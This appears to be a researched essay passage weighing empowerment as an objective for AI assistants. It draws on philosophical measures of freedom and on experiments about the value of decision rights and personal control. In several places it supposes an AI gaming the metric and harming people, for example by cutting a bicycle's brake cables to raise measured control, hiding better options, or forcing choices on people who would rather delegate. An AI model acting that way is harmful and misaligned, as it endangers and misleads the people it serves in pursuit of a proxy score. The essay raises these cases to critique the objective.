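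An AI could instead assume that every order of preference over the four vehicles is equally likely. If her favourite is worth 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 1, then the best option in a menu is worth 2.5 points on average when the menu has one option, 3.33 when it has two and 3.75 when it has three, no matter which vehicles they are. Each extra option adds less than the one before, but menus are ranked just as they would be by counting options. Foster notes this result too. It matters for the empowerment objective because the best-known theorems in its favour also average over goals, giving each goal equal weight, which brings back the counting that Pattanaik and Xu warned about.

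Even the modest claim that a bad option does no harm depends on these models' assumption that people control their choices completely, so nobody takes the bicycle by mistake. Foster cites Walter Bossert for this point. In a house with small children, having the bicycle as an option could make the menu worse.

### What a reasonable person might want

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested considering the tastes a reasonable person might have in the traveller's position. These needn't include the traveller's own tastes. Jones and Sugden call an option significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. In their account, adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise makes no difference.

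This rule contradicts the no-choice axiom, although it seems like a good way to exclude the bicycle. Suppose every reasonable person prefers the car to the bicycle. Adding the car to the bicycle is then significant, so having both is better than having only the bicycle. Adding the bicycle to the car is insignificant, so having both is no better than having only the car. The car alone must therefore be better than the bicycle alone, but under the no-choice axiom the two are equal.

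Barberà and colleagues trace the conflict to two reasons for valuing choice. One is that it helps people get what they want. The other, which they connect with John Stuart Mill, is that making significant choices develops a person's character. Adding an option can help with the first and hinder the second. Someone comparing three similar flats may have to think hard about what matters to them. If a fourth flat turns up that is obviously better and cheaper, they get a better home but no longer have much to think about. An AI whose goal was to give people practice in choosing would therefore sometimes have to hide options that are clearly better.

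In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting the options on a menu that at least one reasonable person would rank best. A menu with one option always scores 1, so the no-choice axiom still holds. But the measure violates Jones and Sugden's principle that a significant addition always increases freedom. If the traveller has only the bicycle and then gets a car, her score stays at 1, because no reasonable person would choose the bicycle over the car.

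All three of the traveller's original menus score 2 by this count. The bicycle adds nothing. The two cars score as high as the car and the train because some reasonable people prefer red and others blue. Even if nobody cared about the colour, both cars would count because they would tie for best.

Someone also has to decide who counts as reasonable, and Barberà and colleagues point out that Jones and Sugden take this as given. A person with unusual tastes may score poorly as a result. If the traveller loves something that no reasonable person would choose, being able to do it adds nothing to her score.

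### Does freedom have value whatever the options?

Counting options would seem less naive if freedom were valuable regardless of what people were free to do. Ian Carter holds this view, and *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Côté, 2021) sets out his case. Carter calls this kind of value non-specific and compares freedom to money, which people can sensibly want more of before they know how they will spend it.

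One of Carter's arguments is about a prisoner who is overjoyed at being released. The prisoner needn't have a particular plan, so the joy seems to be about being free to do things in general. Carter also argues that our aims change, and more freedom now leaves us better prepared for aims we don't yet have. He adds that liberals, who want the state to stay neutral about how people should live, can't consistently rule on which freedoms are worth having. Finally, he thinks people need freedom in general to live autonomously, because autonomy includes taking risks, holding to principles and admitting mistakes, and these can involve almost any action.

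The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka reply that we care about particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech and conscience, and have no interest in the total amount of freedom. On their view, particular freedoms matter because they help people live good lives or because the state must protect them to treat citizens with equal respect. This reply explains the prisoner's joy fairly well. Released prisoners can expect to see their families, choose their meals and go for walks. They might be less pleased to be released into an empty desert, even though they could walk in many directions there.

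The argument from changing aims is better, but it supports flexibility more than counting options. It gives us a reason to keep options we might come to want, but not the bicycle with failing brakes. Carter's argument from neutrality is the closest to the case for an empowerment objective, and it has the same weakness. We may not know which options matter most to a stranger, but we know enough to rank a working train above that bicycle.

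Carter's neutral measure of freedom counts the actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, and gives an action more weight if its foreseeable effects cover a larger region of space and time. If you can start an avalanche by clapping your hands and I can't, being able to clap gives you more freedom than it gives me. An AI that tried to increase freedom by this measure would have a reason to make people's actions have large effects, whether or not anybody wanted those effects.

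Côté agrees with Carter that freedom has value in itself, but adds that it is also useful, because having options teaches people what they like and so makes them better at choosing. A traveller who has always driven might try a train and find that she prefers it. If an assistant inferred from her past trips that she loves driving and booked a car every time, it would keep her from learning this.

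### Options that are hard to take

All of these measures treat an option as either available or unavailable. Nicolas Côté questioned this in a 2020 article, which the commentary *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses. In one example, Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina have the same four options every evening for a week: job applications, logic problems, essays, or drinks with friends. Both would enjoy the drinks most but have resolved to work. Regina keeps her resolutions, while Willy nearly always ends up in the pub. Côté thinks Willy is less free than Regina, even though they have the same options.

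His solution is to weight each option by the chance that the person would succeed in choosing it if they intended to, and add up the weights. If Regina would always succeed with all four options, she scores 4. If Willy is certain to succeed with the drinks but has only a 20% chance with each of the three kinds of work, he scores 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Ordinary counting is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

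The commentary suggests that the idea is useful well beyond weakness of will. For example, a weight could reflect that a poorer person has to work much longer hours than someone else to get the same things. The commentary also identifies a consequence that is harder to accept, which is that someone with no choice at all can come out as freer than someone with several options. A person with a single option that they can always take scores 1, while a person with four options at 20% each scores 0.8.

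Côté's weights also imply that removing an option can increase freedom. If the pub closed and Willy's chance of doing each kind of work rose to 90%, his score would go from 1.6 to 2.7. Economists' models of temptation give another reason people might want fewer options.

Empowerment can reflect the difference between Willy and Regina, but only if its designers calculate it from people's intentions. The usual calculation assumes that a person could choose any available action, which gives both Willy and Regina 2 bits. A calculation based on intentions would still give Regina 2 bits, but it would give Willy about 0.32 because most of his intentions lead to the pub.

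### Empowerment is a kind of counting

Empowerment ignores duplicate actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent picked among the 100 actions at random, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, because it would rarely pick the one that is different.

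If we treat such duplicates as one option and actions are reliable, a person who can bring about any of *k* distinguishable outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's alternative measure gives the same figure when the person can reach each of *k* goals with certainty. Empowerment then satisfies all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, because a single outcome is always worth 0 bits, two are worth more than one, and adding the same new outcome to two menus doesn't change which is larger. By their theorem, it must rank menus by the number of distinct outcomes they offer.

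The logarithm makes a difference only when an AI has to compare the sizes of gains, for example because it faces a risk. Four certain options are worth 2 bits, and an even chance of having one option or sixteen is also worth 2 bits on average. An AI that maximised the plain number of options would take the gamble, because it gives 8.5 options on average.

The table gives the scores for the traveller, calculated with the values and weights above. In the last row, the vehicle she uses counts as part of the outcome.

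| Measure | Red car, blue car | Red car, train | Red car, train, dangerous bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Groups of similar options | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted attributes | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Value of the best option today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected value of the best option, with uncertain tastes | 8.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Options a reasonable person might rank best | 2 | 2 | 2 |
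| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

Designers could change the last row by describing the outcome differently. If they ignored the vehicle and recorded only whether the traveller arrived or ended up in hospital, both menus without the bicycle would give her 0 bits, because she arrives whatever she chooses. Adding the bicycle would give her some control, and more of it the likelier the bicycle was to crash. She would have about 0.32 bits if it crashed half the time and a full bit if it always crashed. An AI maximising this number would therefore have a reason to make the bicycle more dangerous, for example by cutting its brake cables.

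Some economists have also turned to information theory to measure freedom. In 1996, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring it by the entropy of people's choices, which is high when they choose many different things about equally often. Chen and colleagues applied a version of this to American household spending from 2004 to 2017. Their index hardly changed until 2009, then rose by about a third of a bit, the same increase as if evenly spread spending had gone from 80,000 products to 100,000. This shows that spending became more varied, but not that the new products were worth having. The index also varied little between rich and poor households, because it depends on how people divide their spending, not on how much they spend.

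Menus are also hard to define when people's choices affect each other. If two passengers want the last seat on a train, each can have it only if the other doesn't take it. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, deals with this by measuring the mutual information between what people do and what happens to them, which machine-learning researchers call effective empowerment. His example is the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. Refusing a driver's order to give up a seat was on a black passenger's menu, but it could lead to arrest and the loss of a job, and very few people did it.

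If 99 passengers in 100 gave up their seats and the police always arrested the one who refused, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit, because passengers could choose between standing and being arrested. Rommeswinkel's measure is more realistic here, but it would give an equally low score if 99 diners in 100 freely ordered the same dish.

Rommeswinkel derives a rule for a policymaker who adds the information measure to a separate estimate of how good the likely outcomes are. An arrest can therefore count against a bus system even if the threat of arrest leaves passengers with a choice. An AI that maximised only empowerment would not estimate how good the outcomes are.

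## Do people want control for its own sake?

An assistant can be useful without giving anyone control. If it always keeps a flat at the temperature the tenant likes, giving the tenant control of the thermostat won't make them more comfortable. The tenant may still want that control. The case for an empowerment objective is much stronger if people want to decide for themselves even when deciding has no other benefit.

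Asking people whether they want control for its own sake doesn't settle the question, because someone who says that having a say at work matters to them may be thinking of the better shifts they would get. Economists have instead measured what people will give up to keep a decision right, which is the authority to make a given choice oneself. Part of what people give up reflects how much they value the better results they expect from keeping that right. This is the right's instrumental value, and anything they give up beyond it is the right's intrinsic value. The two are hard to separate because the instrumental value varies from person to person, depending on how much they dislike risk, how well they expect someone else to choose, and whether they care what the other person earns.

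### Pricing a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) used a laboratory experiment in Zurich to separate the value people place on control itself from the value of the outcomes it brings. One participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can pass it to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs money, and only the person in charge pays.

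The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent make the decision. The agent has already chosen his effort, which she can't see, and he makes the decision if his effort is at least as high as her minimum. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away. If she named a higher number, she might keep a decision that she would rather have given away.

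In one version of the game, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if she runs it and 190 if the agent does. A failed project pays her 100. If she keeps the decision, her best choice is an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. She then gets 184 points with a 60% chance and 64 with a 40% chance, which is 136 on average. If the agent takes over with an effort of 40, she gets 190 with a 40% chance and 100 with a 60% chance, which is also 136 on average. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore set the minimum at 40.

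Suppose she sets it at 60 instead. If the agent took over with that effort, she would earn 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154 points on average. She treats keeping the decision and earning 136 points as equal to giving it up and earning 154, so the decision itself is worth 18 points to her, or about 13% of 136.

Real people don't care only about averages, so the experiment had a second part. The principals saw the lotteries that their own choices had produced, in random order and with no mention of projects or agents. For each one, they stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of the lottery, which economists call its certainty equivalent. The intrinsic value of the decision right is the difference between the two prices:

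$$V = CE(\text{delegation lottery}) - CE(\text{control lottery})$$

The lotteries also included payments to another participant. If a principal dislikes risk or cares about other people's earnings, this should affect her prices and her choices in the first part in the same way, so the effects should cancel out.

On average, principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher than the control lotteries. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on the decision right and 16% put a negative value on it. The average value was positive in all ten versions of the game. Doubling the payoffs roughly doubled the value of the decision right, from about one Swiss franc to about two.

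The size of the gap, 16.7%, is less certain than its sign. The gap is only 7.1% when measured by the lotteries' average payoffs instead of the prices people gave them. This is likely in part because delegating is safer. In the example, a principal who keeps the decision and fails is left with 64 points because she has paid for the effort, while one who delegates always gets at least 100. People who dislike risk will therefore price the delegation lottery higher. This effect cancels out only if they disliked risk just as much when they set the minimum effort.

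A principal might also refuse to hand over the decision to anyone who works less hard than she would. She would then set both numbers at 60, as in the example, and the method would count her preference for fairness as a preference for control. This can't explain most of the result, because the two chances of success were equal in only 11.5% of cases. The principals also saw both lotteries side by side before confirming their choices, so they could correct mistakes.

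### Paying to choose between equals

A simpler method is to offer people options they like equally and see whether they will pay to be the one who chooses. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) did this online with 1,422 people.

In the first step, each person made ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, Lottery A gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. Lottery B gave equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize. A computer adjusted the larger prize to find the amount at which the person switched lotteries. For someone who cares only about average earnings, this amount is 2,100, because both lotteries then pay 1,350 on average. More cautious people need a larger prize to choose Lottery B.

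In the second step, the person saw lottery A next to the version of B that they liked equally well. They could either pay to choose between the two themselves or let an anonymous participant choose for them. If the two lotteries really are equally good, who chooses makes no difference to the person's prospects.

On average, people would pay 67 points to choose for themselves, or 5% of the lottery's value, but the median was only 12 points. About 54% would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have somebody else choose. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's value on average, and those who wanted to delegate would give up 9%.

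If we treat the payoff as the later state of the world, choosing here gives a person about 0.66 bits of empowerment and delegating gives none. So an AI that maximised empowerment would give the choice to everyone, including the 27% who would have paid to avoid it.

The method fails if participants preferred one of the lotteries. Those who kept the choice picked A 49.3% of the time, but that is weak evidence of indifference, since half might have preferred A and the other half B. The 49% of participants whose earlier choices were the most consistent provide better evidence. Freundt and colleagues estimate that these participants could have gained less than 1% of the lottery's value by picking the better one, yet were willing to pay 5.6% on average to keep the choice.

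Participants also filled in standard psychological questionnaires about how much control they like to have and how much they feel they have. Their answers were almost unrelated to what they would pay. Evidence that people feel in control of their lives therefore can't replace evidence that they would pay to make one more decision.

The participants in these experiments were mostly European, but Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found the same preference in large samples of the general population in nine countries. Its strength varied widely from country to country, and within countries it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity.

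### Self-reliance, independence or power

People might pay for the right to make a decision because they like carrying out their own decisions, dislike being subject to someone else's, or enjoy having power over others. An AI that serves many people can help all of them carry out their own decisions at once, but it can't satisfy everyone's wish for power, because giving one person power over another takes control away from the other.

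In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. Some principals faced a human agent, as before. Others faced only a computer program that chose its effort at random. These principals had nobody to dominate or be independent of, so if they still valued the decision right, the reason had to be something like self-reliance. A third group faced the same program, but a person who made no decisions received the agent's earnings. If people wanted power, they should have valued the decision right more in this group than when facing the program alone. If they wanted independence, they should have valued it even more when the agent was a human who made his own decisions.

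Principals in both countries valued the decision right, and self-reliance was the only motive with a statistically significant effect. The Zurich results are also evidence against a taste for power as the motive. Principals there valued the decision right less when their interests conflicted more with the agent's, even though getting one's own way involves the most power in those cases. Bartling and colleagues suggest that deciding is more pleasant when the decision also benefits someone else.

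The evidence on independence is mixed. In another experiment with a different design, Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel found that people paid for independence. Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could leave the choice to a coin toss. The average payment fell from 67 points to 33, so people seem to have paid about half of the original amount to keep another person from choosing for them. Among the most consistent participants, the average fell to 15 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

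The difference may depend on whether people have a plan to carry out. Principals in the French and Japanese experiment had one, because they had picked a project and an effort level. Someone choosing between two equally good lotteries has no plan, and may care mostly about not having a stranger decide the outcome. If so, helping someone with a project they have started differs from offering them a choice between similar insurance policies, even if both add the same number of bits of empowerment.

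How much people value control also varies with how they share a decision. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran the Zurich experiment with individuals and with pairs who had to agree on every choice. Individuals valued the decision right at 17.0%, almost exactly the original figure, and pairs valued it at 17.6%. But the 21 of 30 pairs in which both members were content with how they had decided valued it at only 8.6%, and in four of the ten games their average was not significantly different from zero. The other nine pairs, in which at least one member felt excluded or had given up at some point, valued it at 38.7%.

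Nine pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers sorted them by answers given after the experiment. People who are losing an argument with their partner may place more value on the decisions they have left. Another possible explanation is that pairs who didn't talk things through set a poor minimum effort, and the method counted their mistakes as valuing control for its own sake. If talking to a partner halves the value of a decision right by removing mistakes, then part of the 17% that individuals give up in the other experiments may be a mistake too.

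### Choosing in the dark

People may also pay for control because they overestimate what it will get them. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler tried to account for this in a 2014 experiment with quiz questions. Participants could bet on their own answer or on another participant's, and they reported how likely each answer was to be right. By their own estimates, their own answer was the better bet 56.4% of the time, but they bet on it 64.9% of the time. They gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings, which the researchers call a control premium.

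If people reported their beliefs accurately, this shows that overconfidence about the quiz isn't the whole explanation. But nobody knew each participant's true chance of answering a given question correctly, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who bet on themselves were wrong about their chances.

Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, removed this uncertainty by selling a decision right that was obviously useless. Their 138 participants first spent five minutes adding numbers and five minutes counting the letters b, d, p and q in ten-letter strings, and 95% preferred adding numbers. They then had to do one of the tasks again, and someone had to choose between two boxes labelled Task A and Task B. Nobody knew which box held which task, and participants had to answer questions showing that they understood this. The chance of getting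 the preferred task was 50% whoever chose.

Participants could still offer up to 50 euro cents to choose a box themselves. About 41% offered nothing, 19% offered the full 50 cents, and the average offer was 19 cents. Participants also estimated their chance of getting the task they wanted if they chose the box and if someone else did. About 26% thought their own blind choice was more likely to succeed than another person's, a belief psychologists call an illusion of control. They offered 26 cents on average, compared with 16 cents from everyone else.

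The illusion therefore accounts for some of the demand for control, but probably not most of it. The 53% of participants who correctly put both chances at 50% still offered 15 cents on average, although more than half of them offered nothing. If everyone had made offers like theirs, the average would have been only about a fifth lower. Sloof and von Siemens also point out that they didn't vary who had the illusion, so some other trait might explain both the false belief and the higher offers.

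The Zurich researchers had looked for the same illusion and found little of it. At the end of their experiment, participants could pay to roll the dice that decided whether they won, instead of letting the experimenter roll them, but 91% of the principals would pay nothing. A belief that rolling the dice themselves would improve their odds is therefore unlikely to explain the Zurich results. But the illusion may be stronger when people feel they are making a decision, and rolling dice may not feel like one, whereas choosing a box does.

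Why someone wants control matters for an AI assistant. Someone who wants to pick the box because they think they will pick better is after the better task, and they might be happy to let someone else choose if the assistant explained the odds and they believed it. But if they know the odds and still want to pick, they would lose something if the assistant picked for them, even if it got them the task they preferred.

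### From small sums to larger decisions

All these amounts are small. In the lottery experiment, 67 points were worth less than seven pence, which people can easily spend out of curiosity or boredom. In Zurich, the value doubled with the stakes, which is somewhat reassuring. But an increase from one franc to two is little evidence of how much people would give up to choose their own surgeon, or whether they would want to choose.

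Evidence from larger decisions is harder to interpret. Bartling and colleagues cite a 2000 study by the economist Barton Hamilton, which found that entrepreneurs in effect give up earnings to be self-employed. They also mention that the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham abandoned a merger in 1998 because their executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. The entrepreneurs may have enjoyed deciding for themselves, but they may also have liked the hours or expected to get rich. The executives also had salaries and reputations to protect. Experiments with small sums can rule out such explanations because so little else is at stake.

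Important decisions also come with responsibility. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found in 2012 that some people let someone else choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, even when they gain nothing by avoiding the blame. A family deciding whether to continue a relative's treatment has far more reason to want someone else to decide than a student with two lotteries does. We can't tell from the price of a box in Amsterdam how often this wish is stronger than the desire for control.

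The experiments also measure what people will pay for one more decision when they have few others to make. Freundt and colleagues note that, as with other goods, each additional amount of autonomy may be worth less than the one before. Someone who would pay 5% to make one choice might pay nothing to make the fiftieth of the day, or might pay to avoid it. An assistant that kept handing small decisions back to its user could soon reach that point.

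Being asked might also change what people want. Every participant in these experiments had to say whether they wanted to keep the decision, and giving it up may feel like a loss once the question has been raised. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that people might be better off if someone else chose without asking them. If an AI assistant asks people whether they want to decide, some may therefore say yes even though they wouldn't have missed the choice had it not asked.

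### Looking for more options

In the experiments so far, the options were nearly the same whoever decided. An empowerment objective would also give people more options, so it matters whether they want them.

Most people seem to value larger menus when they judge menus for others. In *Freedom counts* (2025), 4,902 people in ten countries compared menus of options as spectators, in a setting relevant to public policy. An overwhelming majority gave freedom intrinsic value, and a large majority used rules based on the size of the menu to judge which offered more freedom. These rules are close to the counting that Pattanaik and Xu called naive, which suggests that ordinary people find counting options less strange than philosophers do. However, as spectators, the participants didn't have to read through the options for themselves, choose one or live with the result.

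Video games show what people do when the options are their own and nobody pays them to add more. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Franziska Brändle and colleagues published an analysis of 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them to make new objects, which they can combine in turn. The game has 720 objects and therefore about 260,000 possible pairs, most of which produce nothing.

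The researchers wanted to know how players choose which pair to try. Players might try whatever they have used least, to reduce their uncertainty, or they might try to make objects that will let them make many more. A human, for instance, seems promising because people can do something with most other things. To model the second strategy, the researchers gave each object an empowerment value based on how many further objects it could help create. Players don't know the recipes, so the researchers trained a neural network to guess from the meanings of the objects' names which pairs would work and what they would produce. A pair scored highly if it was likely to work and its probable result could help create many more objects.

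These scores helped predict what players tried, even after allowing for how unfamiliar the objects were. The researchers concluded that players are intrinsically motivated to create things that empower them to create more. In a version of the game without recognisable objects, where players couldn't use what they knew about the world, the preference for empowering combinations disappeared. So people apparently use the meanings of things to guess where the useful options are, whereas a machine that counts distinguishable states doesn't use those meanings.

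It is less clear that the players wanted options for their own sake. Little Alchemy 2 is a game about discovering objects, and a player who wanted only to discover as many as possible would also make the objects that lead to the most discoveries. In the Zurich experiment, principals gave up money to keep control, so researchers could measure how much they valued it, but players of Little Alchemy 2 rarely have to give up anything for more options. A better test would have them choose between an object they would enjoy making that leads to no others and a dull one that leads to many.

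In 2025 Aly Lidayan, Yuqing Du and colleagues compared children, adults and AI agents in Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. They calculated how varied each player's situations were, how much the player was learning, and how much empowerment the player had. Only variety and empowerment were consistently associated with how far people progressed. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. But making a pickaxe lets a player do more and is also how players progress in Crafter, so empowerment would correlate with progress even if players cared only about progress.

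Another 2025 study, by Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, is closer to the formula for empowerment. A person has more empowerment when their actions have reliable effects and when different actions have different effects. The researchers varied these two features and found that both children and adults were sensitive to them when working out what causes what and deciding how to intervene. It is harder to tell whether people value control for its own sake, because control also helps them learn. A child who prefers a toy with a different sound for every button may enjoy controlling it, or may be finding out how it works and lose interest once they know.

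## Does having control make people better off?

People will pay to make a decision themselves, but this doesn't show that control is good for them, because people also buy harmful things such as cigarettes. To justify an empowerment objective, control would also have to make people healthier, happier, or better off in some other way.

Whether control makes people better off is hard to test because control usually comes with other good things. Someone who can afford to leave a bad job has more control than a colleague who can't, but also has more money. A fair test would give two groups the same experiences and let only one group influence them. Psychologists ran this kind of test on dogs in the 1960s, using electric shocks.

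### The same shocks, with and without control

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped two groups of eight dogs into hammocks and gave each dog 64 shocks to the hind feet. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and they learned to do so. Dogs in the second group received shocks of matching length, but their panels did nothing. Psychologists call such animals yoked because what happens to them depends on what other animals do. A third group of eight received no shocks.

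The first two groups of dogs received nearly the same shocks, but only one group had control. If the two groups later behaved differently, control was the likely reason. Comparing shocked dogs with unshocked dogs would show only the effect of the shocks.

A day later, each dog went into a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor gave a shock that ended when the dog jumped the barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. Only one of the unshocked dogs, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks, failed that often. A week later, five of the six still failed on every trial.

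Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They thought the yoked dogs had stopped trying because they had learned that a shock was just as likely to end whether or not they acted. This idea is very close to empowerment. If a shock ends within a second 90% of the time when a dog presses the panel and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the dog has about 0.53 bits of control over whether the shock ends, but it has none if the two chances are equal.

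The dogs with and without control weren't perfectly matched. The yoked dogs received shocks of the other group's average length, so no dog had exactly the same experience as a partner. Seligman and Maier also excluded two dogs that never learned to press the panel, which may have left better learners in the group with control. One of these excluded dogs escaped normally when they tested it in the box 48 hours later, but earlier work had found that helplessness wore off by then.

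A second experiment makes it less likely that these flaws explain the result. Dogs that learned to escape in the box before receiving shocks they couldn't stop still escaped normally afterward. They also pressed the useless panels more often than other dogs did. Dogs whose first shocks in the box were inescapable got no such protection, so earlier experience in the box protected dogs only if they had control there.

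### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of learned helplessness in 2016, after decades of research on rats. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the newer account and the experiments behind it. In the experiments, one rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a second rat receives the same shocks but has no control over them.

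In the revised theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged stress, and animals learn that they have control, rather than learning to be helpless as the original theory held. Shocks activate cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. These cells release serotonin in other regions, which inhibits escape and increases fear. If the animal can stop the shocks, its medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, detects this and reduces the activity of the brainstem cells. Blocking the brainstem cells during inescapable shocks prevents the later passivity. Activating them with a drug produces the same passivity in rats that have had no shocks.

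The revision attributes the effect to control, which seems to help the case for empowerment, but in these experiments control only prevents harm. The dogs that could stop their shocks failed to escape an average of 2.63 times out of ten, compared with 2.25 for dogs that had never been shocked, so control restored normal behavior but did not improve on it. The animal evidence therefore supports giving control to someone in a bad situation much more than it supports adding options to a comfortable life.

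Even in a bad situation, control prevents only some of the harm. Baratta and colleagues report that rats given shocks ran less on their wheels and lost some of their preference for sugar water, whether or not they could stop the shocks. Their stress hormones also rose by the same amount in both groups. Researchers often treat a weaker preference for sugar as a sign that an animal enjoys things less, so if wellbeing is pleasure, control did not prevent an important harm.

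Researchers soon tried milder versions with people. Hiroto (1974) used loud noise and found that people who had been unable to stop it were worse at escaping noise later. People also did worse if they generally thought outcomes were outside their control, or if they were led to think the task depended on chance. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect carried over between different tasks. Inescapable noise made people worse at anagrams, and insoluble problems made them worse at escaping noise.

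Unsolvable problems also make people feel they have failed, whereas the shocks presumably didn't make the dogs feel this way. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, a 2026 study, uses unsolvable anagrams to make people feel helpless. It acknowledges the criticism that the anagrams may simply cause stress, but assumes that they produce something like helplessness.

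### Plants in a nursing home

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested the idea in a Connecticut nursing home in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. These residents could make some choices, and each had a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

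Three weeks later, the residents given more responsibility had become more alert and active than those on the other floor. The average happiness rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other. These ratings cover 45 residents and come from *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness.

The difference was statistically significant, but the test assumed the researchers had assigned residents individually, when they had assigned whole floors, and only two of them. They had picked floors with similar residents, but Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor might still have had fitter residents, more sunlight or kinder staff. The experiment also combined a speech about responsibility with real choices, so it can't show which of them helped.

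The study became famous mainly for what Langer and Rodin reported 18 months later. By then, 7 of the 47 residents (15%) in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 (30%) in the other. They originally gave a *z*-score of 3.14 for this difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. The next year they corrected the score to 1.73, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance, and called for a more cautious interpretation. Green (2014), a psychologist, ran a more common test on the same deaths and also found no significant difference.

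Hall goes too far in the other direction by concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. Even if we ignore the problem with the floors, the study had so few residents that its figures are compatible with more responsibility lowering the death rate by 32 percentage points, raising it by about 2, or anything in between. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether control helps people live longer.

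### When the visits stopped

In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz published an experiment that better isolated the effect of control. College students visited residents of a retirement home over about two months. One group of residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed. A second group had no say but knew when to expect them. A third received visits at unpredictable times, and a fourth received none. Each group had only about ten people.

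Residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew the schedule did equally well, and both groups became healthier and more enthusiastic about life than the third and fourth groups. Those who only knew the schedule had no control over the visits, so an AI measuring empowerment would have predicted a difference between the first two groups. A simpler explanation is that people like having something to look forward to.

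Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study and found that the benefits had disappeared. Residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply once the visits stopped, while the other two groups had stayed fairly stable.

The residents who only knew the schedule also declined, though they had no control to lose, so the results don't show that losing control hurts more than gaining it helps. Losing company can't fully explain the decline either, because residents with unpredictable visits also lost company and didn't decline in the same way. With ten people in a group, a few unrelated illnesses could also have caused much of the difference.

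Langer and Rodin had encouraged residents to see themselves as responsible people, and they could keep doing so after the researchers left. Schulz's residents controlled one thing, which somebody else then took away. Giving people control that depends on an outside service may therefore be riskier than giving them control they can keep. For example, an AI that lets someone run their own household could leave them worse off than before if the company behind it shut down.

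### Job control and heart disease

Such small experiments can't detect modest effects on serious illness, so researchers also follow large numbers of workers for years. The best-known example is Whitehall II, a study of 10,308 British civil servants that began in 1985. In 1997 Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that civil servants with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease over the next five years or so. People with low control in two surveys three years apart had 1.93 times the odds of developing it as people with high control in both.

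Civil servants in lower grades have less money as well as less control, but low control still predicted disease after the researchers adjusted for grade. It also predicted disease when managers rated how much control each job allowed. The managers' ratings are useful because a worker in poor health or low spirits may describe an ordinary job as unusually restrictive.

Later studies found a much weaker link. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 of them in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*. People with low job control had 1.10 times the risk of heart disease (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). If 50 in every 1,000 workers with high control developed the disease, about 55 in 1,000 with low control would. High demands at work made almost no difference by themselves (relative risk 1.03).

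Most of the studies also looked at job strain, the combination of high demands and low control. When workers described their own jobs, the risk was 18% higher for those with job strain. When researchers instead scored strain by occupation, the increase was only 6% and no longer statistically significant. Studies with lower participation tended to find larger effects. Bonde and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a causal effect is limited and that any true effect is probably small.

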